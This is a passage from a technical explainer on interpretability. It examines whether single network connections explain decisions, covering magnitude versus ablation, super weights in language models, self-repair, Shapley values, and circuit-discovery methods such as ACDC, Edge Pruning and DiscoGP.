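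| B → "one" | 2 | 6 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

No two columns rank the seven connections in the same order. Both gradient methods give the connection from the top bar to B a score of zero, even though the decision depended on it. B's weighted sum is −1, so a tiny change to the connection leaves B inactive and the output unchanged. Gradients can miss any connection that matters because it keeps a unit switched off.

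The two kinds of ablation give different results for the connection from B to "one". Setting it to zero has no effect, while interchange reduces the lead by 2, but only because it adds a signal that was absent when the network made its decision.

So a connection's importance is defined only after we choose which outputs to compare and what replacement value to use. Even then, the effects of single connections don't sum to the lead they are supposed to explain. The drops in the "set to zero" column total 9, which is six times the lead.

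### How well magnitude predicts measured effects

Magnitude is widely used, so it matters how often it picks out the same connections as ablation. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this on LeNet-5, a small early image classifier, and on the much larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. Despite the title, they ranked individual weights, not neurons. They sorted each network's weights by magnitude, split them into tenths, and ran three experiments.

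The first test of a weight's importance was to set it alone to zero and measure the network's accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10, slightly more than 25% of the top tenth of weights by magnitude were also in the top tenth by effect on accuracy, about the highest overlap on either dataset. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so magnitude gives some information about a weight's effect, but ranking by magnitude missed nearly three-quarters of the weights that seemed to matter most. An appendix reports a higher overlap of 42% for a LeNet trained on charts of futures prices, though that network's accuracy was only about 55%.

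Noise may explain part of the mismatch. Chen and colleagues warn that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by barely more than the noise level, so the overlap is most reliable for LeNet. Each dataset has 60,000 images, a tenth of them set aside for testing, so accuracy can take only 6,001 values. ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights, so a great many must tie, and the order of tied weights in the ranking by effect is meaningless.

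The researchers next changed all the weights in one tenth at once, either by adding or subtracting a fixed amount or by scaling each weight in proportion to its size. As a control, they made the same change to a random tenth. Each cell below gives the reported loss of accuracy for the top tenth, then for the random tenth.

| Network and dataset | Add | Subtract | Multiply | Divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
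| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 45.2 / 6.3 | 38.4 / 7.4 | 74.4 / 5.1 | 79.3 / 3.3 |
| ResNet-18, Mini-ImageNet | 32.9 / 10.7 | 15.7 / 2.4 | 63.0 / 3.4 | 72.4 / 2.5 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 33.8 / 7.6 | 39.5 / 4.9 | 66.6 / 3.4 | 71.9 / 3.9 |
| ResNet-50, Mini-ImageNet | 36.2 / 4.3 | 40.4 / 4.5 | 64.0 / 4.6 | 55.6 / 4.5 |

Multiplying and dividing change large weights the most, so the test itself produces some of the effect in those columns. Adding and subtracting are fairer tests, and under them changing the top tenth of weights still did three to nine times as much damage as changing the random tenth. Magnitude is evidently some indication of sensitivity when many weights change together.

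The exact sizes of the losses are less reliable. The paper labels them as percentage points, but its charts suggest that the Mini-ImageNet models were at most about 40% accurate to begin with, so they couldn't have lost 72 points.

Many of the lower tenths did no more damage than the random control. There were some odd exceptions. In ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet, for example, subtracting from the weights in any one of three low-magnitude tenths caused a drop of 21.4 points, more than in the top tenth. Chen and colleagues give no estimates of variance and treat such results as observations that need confirming.

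The last experiment set one tenth of the weights to zero, held them there, and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. The networks could compensate for losing any tenth except the top one. Without the top tenth, both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing, while LeNet did somewhat better than guessing.

When the researchers removed smaller slices of the top tenth of weights from the ResNets, the permanent damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The networks recovered almost fully from losing the other slices. They caution that removing the whole top tenth takes away much of a network's capacity, so its failure to recover may not mean that those particular weights were irreplaceable.

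A large magnitude is therefore weak evidence that a weight matters, even on average over a test set. A weight that does matter on average may still not explain any one decision.

### Weights that every output needs

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, and the model produced gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 of the other largest weights instead, including some larger than this one, only reduced average accuracy to 69.2%. They call it a super weight, and they found between one and six in each of the models they list.

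Yu and colleagues locate super weights by looking for a spike in both the input and the output of an MLP's last set of weights. If one incoming activation and one weight are both far larger than the rest, their product dominates the output. In Llama-7B, this happens in an early layer and puts a very large value into one entry of the residual stream. The value keeps the same size and position through the later layers, whatever the prompt. When they removed the super weight but restored that value, the model regained about 42% of the accuracy it had lost.

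For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, removing the weight roughly doubled the average probability of "the" and multiplied that of a comma by ten.

The super weight therefore passes a test of necessity for "cold". But it would also pass for most other words that the model predicts correctly, so it doesn't explain why the model predicted "cold" here and a different word elsewhere.

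As in the last layer, whether an important connection explains the output depends on which words are compared. The super weight helps to explain why "cold" ranked above "the", because it lowers the probability of common function words, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it helps to explain why "cold" ranked above "warm".

Later studies found that the spikes vary little with the text. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, ran 1,000 passages through the model OLMo-1B, and the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes each time. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces the spike in Llama 2 to a hidden unit that reacts to the first token. That unit's connection to the affected entry of the residual stream has the same coordinates as the super weight Yu and colleagues list for Llama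 2 7B.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, find that the spikes produce nearly constant activations, which in effect act as extra parameters of the model. They also suppressed the spikes by changing the architecture, without making the models worse at predicting text. So a model may depend heavily on its super weight even though a model with a different design can predict text just as well without one.

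Magnitude is a poor way to find super weights. Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models by removing the weights at positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models they removed the largest weights instead, which had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, since the researchers didn't search them for spikes.

Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, searched for spikes in several mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. All of them had spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when the suspected weights were removed. Some spikes appeared with the original researchers' demonstration prompt but not in an average over 100 varied prompts.

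A model that can no longer write coherently may still pick the right answer from a short list. Removing OLMo-7B's super weights made its perplexity about 4,400 times as high, but its accuracy on four-choice science questions only fell from 73.3% to 60.5%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Much of what favours the right answer over the other three in that model must therefore lie in other connections. Wesel found that Qwen3-MoE also stayed above chance on a multiple-choice test while its text was incoherent. However, OLMo-1B fell to 27.0% on the same science questions as OLMo-7B, which is close to chance.

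## Why the effects of single connections do not add up

In the toy network that tells sevens from ones, cutting each of the seven connections separately produced drops in the winner's lead that added up to 9, although the lead was 1.5. Some of the excess comes from double counting. Hidden unit A adds 3 to the "seven" logit, and that 3 is counted once for the connections into A and again for the connection out of it. Adding up the effects one layer at a time avoids this. In the last layer, the effects and the bias add up to the lead exactly, but in the first layer the drops still total 6.

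That mismatch remains because a connection's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Cutting connections one at a time can therefore mislead, as two smaller examples show.

### Redundancy and cancellation

Suppose two units, each with an activation of 1, connect with weight 1 to a unit that adds them up. If their sum is s, the network's output is

s − ReLU(s − 1)

With both connections in place, s is 2 and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. If we cut either connection, s falls to 1 and the output is 1 − 0, which is still 1. If we cut both, the output is 0, so together they account for the whole output. Their gradients are also zero, because a tiny change in s near 2 changes both terms equally and leaves the output the same. Ranking connections by the effect of cutting each one alone would therefore put these two at the bottom, next to connections that do nothing.

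Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with the opposite problem. An input x reaches the output through three units:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

When x is 1, the output is 1. Removing the first ReLU changes it to 0, removing the second changes it to 2, and removing both leaves it at 1. Each ReLU looks important by itself, but together they contribute nothing. An algorithm that tries deleting one unit at a time, and stops when every deletion changes the output, would keep all three units even though the third alone gives the same output.

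In this example, the effects add up if we keep their signs. The three units contribute 1, −1 and 1, which total 1. The mistake is to treat the size of an effect as a measure of how much the output relies on a part. Redundancy is a more serious problem, because two effects of zero can't add up to 1, whatever their signs.

### Interactions between parts

The missing quantity is an interaction. For two parts a and b,

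effect of removing both = effect of removing a + effect of removing b + interaction

In the redundant network, this equation is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. If the output were ReLU(s − 1), both units would be necessary, and removing either one or both would lower the output by 1. The equation would then be 1 = 1 + 1 − 1.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, the effect of removing a set of parts is the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more parts in the set. The toy network's seven connections have seven single effects and 120 possible interaction terms. Many of these terms may be zero, but a ranking of connections leaves them all out.

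*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looks for such patterns in a language model's circuit for the John-and-Mary task. It sorts them into OR gates, which need only one input, AND gates, which require all their inputs, and ADDER gates, which add their inputs' effects. The OR gates usually join parts in nearby layers, while the AND gates nearly always combine parts with different functions.

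We could also test importance by ablating everything and restoring one part, instead of removing one part from an intact network. This test seems equally reasonable, but it can reverse the result. In the redundant network, restoring either connection raises the output from 0 to 1, so each seems fully responsible for the output. In the network that needs both units, restoring only one does not change the output.

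Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran both tests on attention heads, using activations from a second prompt as replacements. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.92 when the second prompt only swapped the names. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. Interactions tend to grow with the difference between the original activations and their replacements, so they can go unnoticed when the two prompts are very similar.

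They also examined 129 small transformers, compiled from short programs, that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. In 99 of these, no part they tested had a measurable interaction with the rest of the model. A method's success on such models is therefore weak evidence that it will work on trained ones.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide what a group of players earns together. It gives each player the average amount by which their joining raises the group's earnings, over all the orders in which the players could join. Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2018), in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies*, treated neurons as the players and pruned those with the lowest values. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the idea to large image classifiers.

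If V(S) is the network's performance when only the parts in set S are working, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here n is the number of parts, the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets that are the same size as S. In the redundant network, whichever connection comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each connection comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of ½, and the two values add up to the output.

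Ghorbani and Zou explain that the Shapley value is the only way to divide the total that has the following three properties. A part that never makes a difference gets zero, and interchangeable parts get equal shares. If we add two performance measures, each part's values add as well.

This is a good reply to the objection that the effects of single connections don't add up. But the following table of the drop in output for each cut shows how much the values leave out.

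| Network | Cut first | Cut second | Cut both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough: s − ReLU(s − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Both units are needed: ReLU(s − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| The two ReLUs that cancel | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 and −1 |

The first two networks get identical Shapley values, so the values don't show that cutting one connection leaves the output intact in one network and destroys it in the other. Shapley values divide credit fairly but don't describe the mechanism, and nothing in either network corresponds to the ½. Each ReLU in the cancelling pair still gets a large value.

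An exact calculation also takes an enormous amount of computation, because it needs V for every subset of the parts. The toy network has 128 subsets. The digit classifier of Bulín and Šmídl has 15,880 connections, so its number of subsets has 4,781 digits. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) can use an exact formula because it divides each attention head's importance among only three parts: the queries and keys, which determine where the head reads from, and the values, which determine what it copies.

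For larger problems, researchers estimate the average from a sample of orders. Ghorbani and Zou did this for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a group of weights that the network applies at every position in an image. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

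Shapley values can find parts that a network depends on heavily. But like super weights, these filters matter to performance in general, which doesn't explain why one class scored higher than another. The formula also gives every subset size equal weight, so about half of each value comes from networks with most of their parts missing. Ghorbani and Zou saved time by skipping the smallest subsets, on which the network barely works. It isn't obvious why a part's effect in a nearly empty network should help explain the full network's decision.

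A connection therefore has a definite importance only once we specify which other parts of the network are working, in addition to the outputs to compare and the replacement value. Averaging the connection's effect over all the possible combinations of working parts gives a single number, but it mixes situations that we would want to keep apart.

### Pairs and groups in trained networks

An early test suggested that interactions of this kind are not rare in trained networks, though in principle they could be. For *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) borrowed their method from neuroscience, where researchers damage parts of a brain to learn what those parts do. The team trained a small digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer and removed units by setting all 784 of their incoming weights to zero.

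Removing two units together did more damage than the two single removals combined. For one pair, removing both units made the network misclassify more than half of the sixes, although it classified those same sixes correctly when either unit was removed alone. Removing two other units together improved the recognition of fives by 5.2 percentage points, also more than the combined gains of 3.1 and 0.5 points from removing them separately.

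*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports larger interactions in ten small transformers trained to sort lists of numbers. Ye studied components that had large gradients but seemed to matter little when removed alone. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing all such components in a network at once lowered it by 43.8 points. In one network, removing them one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing them all together lowered it from 73% to zero.

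Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times greater than the individual results predict. This exaggerates the interaction, because Ye compares the joint loss with the average loss from one removal rather than with the sum. In one of the ten networks, the joint loss did not exceed the sum: removing the components individually caused an average loss of 9 points each, and removing them together caused a loss of only 14. Ye also selected components that had little effect alone, among which one would expect to find redundancy. Even so, the joint loss of 73 points is hard to dismiss, since each part appeared useless alone.

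### Self-repair in language models

In language models, later parts often make up for the loss of earlier ones, which researchers call self-repair. They first found it in GPT-2 small's circuit for the John-and-Mary task, where three "name mover" heads help to copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed these heads and found that the model's lead for "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight "backup" heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

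Single ablation therefore underestimates the importance of both groups. When a name mover is removed, the backups compensate, and removing a backup has little effect while the name movers are working. Gong and colleagues prove that each head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model are not always enough to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

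To correct for this, they measure each head's effect with and without the name movers present, and rank heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. The method requires someone to identify the name movers first.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a model with seven billion weights. When they replaced the output of a whole attention layer on prompts about facts, a later attention layer often increased its support for the model's answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

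Researchers had earlier suggested that models learn to repair themselves because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables units. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They identified two mechanisms:

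- **Rescaling.** Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate roughly that this makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers.
- **Less erasure.** Suppose an early head adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

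Neither mechanism needs a spare part waiting for a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is true of self-repair in general. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of its preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they turned it down gradually and measured the contribution of later parts of the model. The contributions closely followed a straight line:

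contribution = own + γλ

The signal's strength λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is the later part's contribution when λ is 0. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so their support for the right verdict rose as the signal weakened. If a part switched on only after a failure, its support would stay flat and then jump.

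In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the John-and-Mary task also followed the law, all with negative slopes. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers, so "backup" may be a misleading name. But the detailed evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and the straight line no longer holds once the signal goes beyond full reversal.

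Some heads also push the output away from the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, which lowered the lead for the right name by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7, so replacing the other 118 as well raised the lead by about 1.

Other recent work indicates that self-repair isn't limited to the John-and-Mary task or to text, and that it may depend on a model's size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that a vision model compensates for a removed block, and that the compensation depends on what the block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports experiments that removed half the eligible heads from language models of several sizes. Repair was weaker in larger models when the removed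 heads included many of those that retrieve information from earlier in the text, and it averaged around zero when the heads were chosen at random.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the part responsible for an output is the one that produced it in the intact model or the ones that would have compensated. To explain why the model chose "Mary" on this occasion, we should describe what the name movers did, and we can leave out any spare that didn't contribute. But ablation, the usual evidence that a part mattered, can't by itself establish that the name movers were responsible, because the model still chooses "Mary" without them.

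Self-repair is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts have far larger effects than the rest, so an important part may still stand out even when its effect is badly underestimated. Parts of borderline importance are easier to rank wrongly, because the model may compensate for some more than for others.

### One connection, several features

A single importance score can also mislead because one connection may have several unrelated roles. One cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by encoding each feature as a pattern of activity across several units. This works well if the features seldom occur together.

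Here is a network that stores three features in two hidden units, with activations h₁ and h₂:

| Feature in the image | h₁ | h₂ | "dog": h₁ − h₂ | "car": h₂ − h₁ | "bird": h₁ + h₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Beak | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correct output has the highest value each time. But a picture with both a snout and a wheel activates both units, just as a beak does, so the network classifies it as a bird.

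The connection from the first unit to "dog" has a weight of 1. When the image shows a snout, this connection is the reason "dog" beats "bird", and cutting it produces a tie. When the image shows a beak, the same connection reduces the lead of the right answer, "bird", and cutting it widens that lead from 1 to 2. If snouts and beaks are equally common, the connection's average effect on the right answer's lead is zero. Averaging the sizes of the effects gives 1 instead, but doesn't show whether the connection helped or hurt in each case.

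Similar averaging occurs in trained networks, whether or not superposition is the cause, so a single accuracy figure for the whole test set can hide large differences between classes. In the digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues studied, removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7. Removing another lowered accuracy by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, and by less than 10 on most of the others.

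Scoring a connection separately for each decision avoids the averaging, but it doesn't show which feature the connection was carrying. In the example, the connection adds exactly 1 to the "dog" logit for either a snout or a beak, so we have to look at the second unit as well to tell them apart.

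## Finding a small set of connections that reproduces a decision

Scoring connections one at a time misses how they interact. The alternative is to search for a whole set at once. The argument's second premise is that some small set is both sufficient and necessary.

Most searches use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a circuit's output is from the full network's:

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

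Here p(y) is the probability the full network assigns to output y, and q(y) is the probability the circuit assigns to it. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the full network assigns "Mary" a probability of 1 as the next word, and the circuit assigns "Mary" and "John" 0.5 each, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

### Removing edges one at a time

Researchers first found circuits by hand, ablating one part after another. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this work with an algorithm called ACDC. An edge in ACDC is the signal from one attention head or MLP to one input of a later component. Each head has three inputs, for its queries, keys and values. ACDC removes an edge by interchange ablation, using a second, altered prompt. The search has four steps:

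1. Start with the full graph, at the output node.
2. Remove one of the edges into the current node and measure the KL divergence from the full network.
3. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges.
4. Move to the next node back towards the input, and continue until no nodes are left.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. In one test, GPT-2 small had to continue sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

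ACDC can handle some redundancy because it tests each edge in the circuit that remains at that point. In the earlier example, either of two connections suffices for an output of 1. ACDC removes the first one it tests because the output doesn't change, then keeps the second because cutting it as well would lower the output to 0. The resulting circuit is sufficient, but which connection it contains depends only on the search order. Conmy and colleagues report that the order affected their results on one task.

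Cancellation is harder to handle because ACDC tests one deletion at a time. It would keep all three units of the earlier network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, even though the first two cancel.

The search also tends to miss parts that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has attention heads that lower the right name's score in the John-and-Mary task, so a full explanation of that name's lead over the wrong one would have to include them. ACDC left them out when Conmy and colleagues judged circuits by that lead, and kept them only at very low thresholds when they used KL divergence instead.

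A circuit found by swapping activations between two prompts also leaves out anything that works identically on both. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from a task about Python code. The model must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set, or "+=" if it is a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type, so swapping activations between them can't reveal the part of the model that copies the name, although the task depends on it. Gao and colleagues used average activations instead and found that this gave more complete circuits.

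### Keeping the top of a ranking

Testing every edge is slow. It is faster to score all the edges at once with edge attribution patching and keep the highest-scoring ones. The edges are the same as in ACDC, but each score describes an edge's effect while all the others are in place. The two redundant connections both score zero, so this method drops both and the output falls to 0.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, gives an idea of how much a ranking can miss in practice. Khadka measured a circuit's fidelity as

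f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL_cut is the divergence after removing every edge, so that f is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an empty circuit. Khadka kept the 3,000 top-ranked edges of GPT-2 small. On prompts that require the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation, they reached an f of only 0.85 to 0.92. On the John-and-Mary task they reached 0.93 to 0.99. Nearly a tenth of the model's edges, chosen by rank, therefore still lacked something that the first task needed.

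Khadka then trained a program by trial and error to remove edges from these lists, rewarding it for smaller circuits as long as f stayed near the maximum for that list. After a little extra training on each of seven new tasks, it found circuits of 290 to 700 edges with an f between 0.89 and 0.995. The program kept some edges that had been ranked too low.

Khadka also tested the circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges that the program found before the extra training. Ablating them almost completely destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size reproduced none of it. This is good evidence that a few per cent of the edges can be both nearly sufficient and necessary for a task. However, the test of necessity lacks Li and Subramani's random-set control.

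### Learning which edges to keep

A third approach treats the choice of edges as a training problem. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, froze a model's weights and gave each edge an adjustable switch z between 0 and 1. A component then receives

Σⱼ [ zⱼ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼ) ỹⱼ ]

where yⱼ is the output of earlier component j on the current prompt and ỹⱼ is its output on the altered one. With z at 1 the edge works normally, and with z at 0 it carries the replacement. Intermediate values mix the two, so gradient descent can adjust all the switches together. During training, random noise pushes most switches to exactly 0 or 1, and the researchers round the rest at the end.

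The training loss is

KL + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

where s is the share of edges removed so far and t is a target that rises during training. The two λs are also adjustable, and training raises the pressure on the circuit to shrink while it falls short of the target. A second set of switches can turn off a whole component, because the search otherwise got stuck with too many edges.

Adjusting switches together can avoid the cancellation problem. If we turn both ReLUs down to 0.9, the output is still 0.9 − 0.9 + 1 = 1, so the circuit gets smaller without losing accuracy. The same is true as we turn both down further, all the way to 0.

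Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on a version of the John-and-Mary task with 30 sentence templates. Every circuit kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Search time | KL, 100,000 examples | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| Top of the attribution ranking | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

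Guessing between the two names would give about 0.69, so only the learned switches beat guessing at this size. More examples didn't help the ranking. The methods were much closer on easier tasks that used a single sentence template or needed only a choice between "he" and "she". Success on a simple task is therefore a poor guide to how well a ranking will do on a harder one.

Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion weights and 3.87 million edges, Bhaskar and colleagues looked for the circuit that evaluates expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt contained a written instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained three worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges was right 87.25% of the time, compared with 89.25% for the full model.

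Those circuits contain less than 0.04% of the edges but a larger share of the weights, because removing an edge leaves the receiving component's weights in place. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that Edge Pruning circuits in GPT-2 used every MLP and every neuron inside it. Their own method puts switches on whole blocks, heads and single neurons at the same time. On the John-and-Mary task, it removed half of the MLPs and 60% to 74% of the MLP neurons. A few hundred edges may therefore give researchers a short list of components to study, but those components still contain many individual connections.

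### Making the rest of the network fail

DiscoGP comes closer to the original question because it has a switch for each weight as well as each edge. Turning off a weight's switch sets the weight to zero. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, describe its loss, which has three parts:

L = L_fidelity + λ_c L_complete + λ_s L_sparse

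- L_fidelity = −Σ log q(ŷ), where ŷ is the original model's output or the correct label, and q is the circuit's probability for it.
- L_complete = −Σ (average over all labels y of log q̃(y)), where q̃ comes from the complement, meaning the network with every switch reversed. It is lowest when the complement gives each label the same probability.
- L_sparse is the expected share of switches that are on.

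The first part rewards sufficiency, the second necessity, and the third small size. In the redundant network, the first and third parts alone favour keeping one connection. But the complement would then contain the other connection and still output 1, so the second part favours keeping both. Keeping one is the better explanation if we want the smallest set that reproduces the output, and keeping both is better if we want every connection that contributed to it.

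However, the complement's failure doesn't necessarily show that the circuit is specific to the task. If the circuit includes a super weight, or any other connection that every output needs, the rest of the network will fail at almost everything.

Wei and colleagues applied DiscoGP to two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, each with a small classifier on top. They also ran the search on versions of these models with random, untrained weights. The table gives accuracy on test recordings.

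| Task | Model | Full trained model | Circuit in trained model | Weights kept | Circuit in random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced or unvoiced | HuBERT | 94.1% | 96.9% | 1.7% | 86.5% |
| 15 vowels | HuBERT | 79.8% | 89.2% | 7.6% | 77.3% |
| 15 vowels | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3% | 85.6% | 3.1% | 74.3% |
| 24 consonants | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 48.1% | 81.2% | 3.9% | 57.6% |
| Keywords | HuBERT | 97.8% | 91.4% | 5.0% | 79.7% |

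Wei and colleagues conclude that the circuits reflect what the models learned in training, since circuits in random networks usually did clearly worse. That seems right, but the search is itself a kind of training and can also assemble a mechanism that wasn't there before. Selecting weights from an untrained network raised accuracy at identifying 15 vowels to 77%, compared with about 7% for guessing.

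Circuits that outperform their full models are an even clearer problem for explanation. Wav2Vec 2.0's vowel circuit is about 30 percentage points more accurate than the full model, so the two must give different answers on at least about 30% of the recordings. The circuit can't explain the full model's decisions on those recordings.

Conmy and colleagues had seen a milder version of this. Some of the methods they compared with ACDC found circuits that seemed to perform a task in networks whose trained weights had been reset.

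### A circuit for one ImageNet class

Training the switches on the network's own decisions, right or wrong, is safer. Zhang (2026) did this for an image classifier in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, while comparing ordinary and pruned models. Existing benchmarks, such as MIB for language models, compare methods of finding circuits on one model at a time. Zhang needed circuits that could be compared between models, and so had to be unusually careful about what counts as reproducing a decision.

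The main model was DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Zhang divided it into 74,160 nodes. Most are single numbers, such as the activation of one MLP neuron, but each attention head's queries form one node, as do its keys and its values. A class circuit is a set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about whether an image belongs to one class, such as "American alligator". Zhang replaced the value of every node outside the circuit with that node's average at the same position in the image.

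To find the circuit for class c, Zhang gave each node an adjustable number m and kept the node if m was above zero. The training images were those of the class and an equal number of others. On each image, the circuit's logit for c competes with its highest logit for any other class, and the search minimises

(error in predicting whether the full model chose c) + λ Σ σ(m)

where σ turns each m into a number between 0 and 1, so that the second term roughly counts the nodes. Zhang also corrected for the way that LayerNorm amplifies whatever remains after ablation.

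Training the switches on the model's decisions matters because switches trained on labels can learn a rule that the model doesn't use. To test this, Zhang relabelled the images of an unrelated class as the target class. A search on these labels found a circuit, with 19.0% of the nodes, that followed the false rule on 92.9% of new images, even though the full model doesn't follow it.

The circuits for 100 classes, chosen by hand before the search, agreed with their models on about 90% of test images. Random circuits of the same size agreed on at most 68%. Half of the test images for each circuit belonged to its class, so a circuit could get many right by luck. Zhang therefore measured fidelity with Cohen's kappa:

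κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To compare models fairly, Zhang trimmed every circuit for a class to the smallest size that reached a common κ, which averaged 0.69. When decisions are split evenly, a κ of 0.69 corresponds to about 85% agreement. At the common κ, the original DeiT-III's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes on average.

This small fraction still comes to about 11,000 nodes for a yes-or-no question about one class, and about 23% of the model's weights feed into them. Even then, the circuit's output differs from the model's on roughly one image in seven.

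The 15.0% isn't a minimum. In a test on 20 of the classes, quadrupling the penalty λ shrank the circuits from 20.6% of the nodes to 7.5%. Zhang also found that training with a stronger penalty could reach the same fidelity as trimming with about 7 percentage points fewer nodes. So the size of the set depends heavily on how we search, and nobody knows how small an adequate set can be.

### Putting pruned weights back

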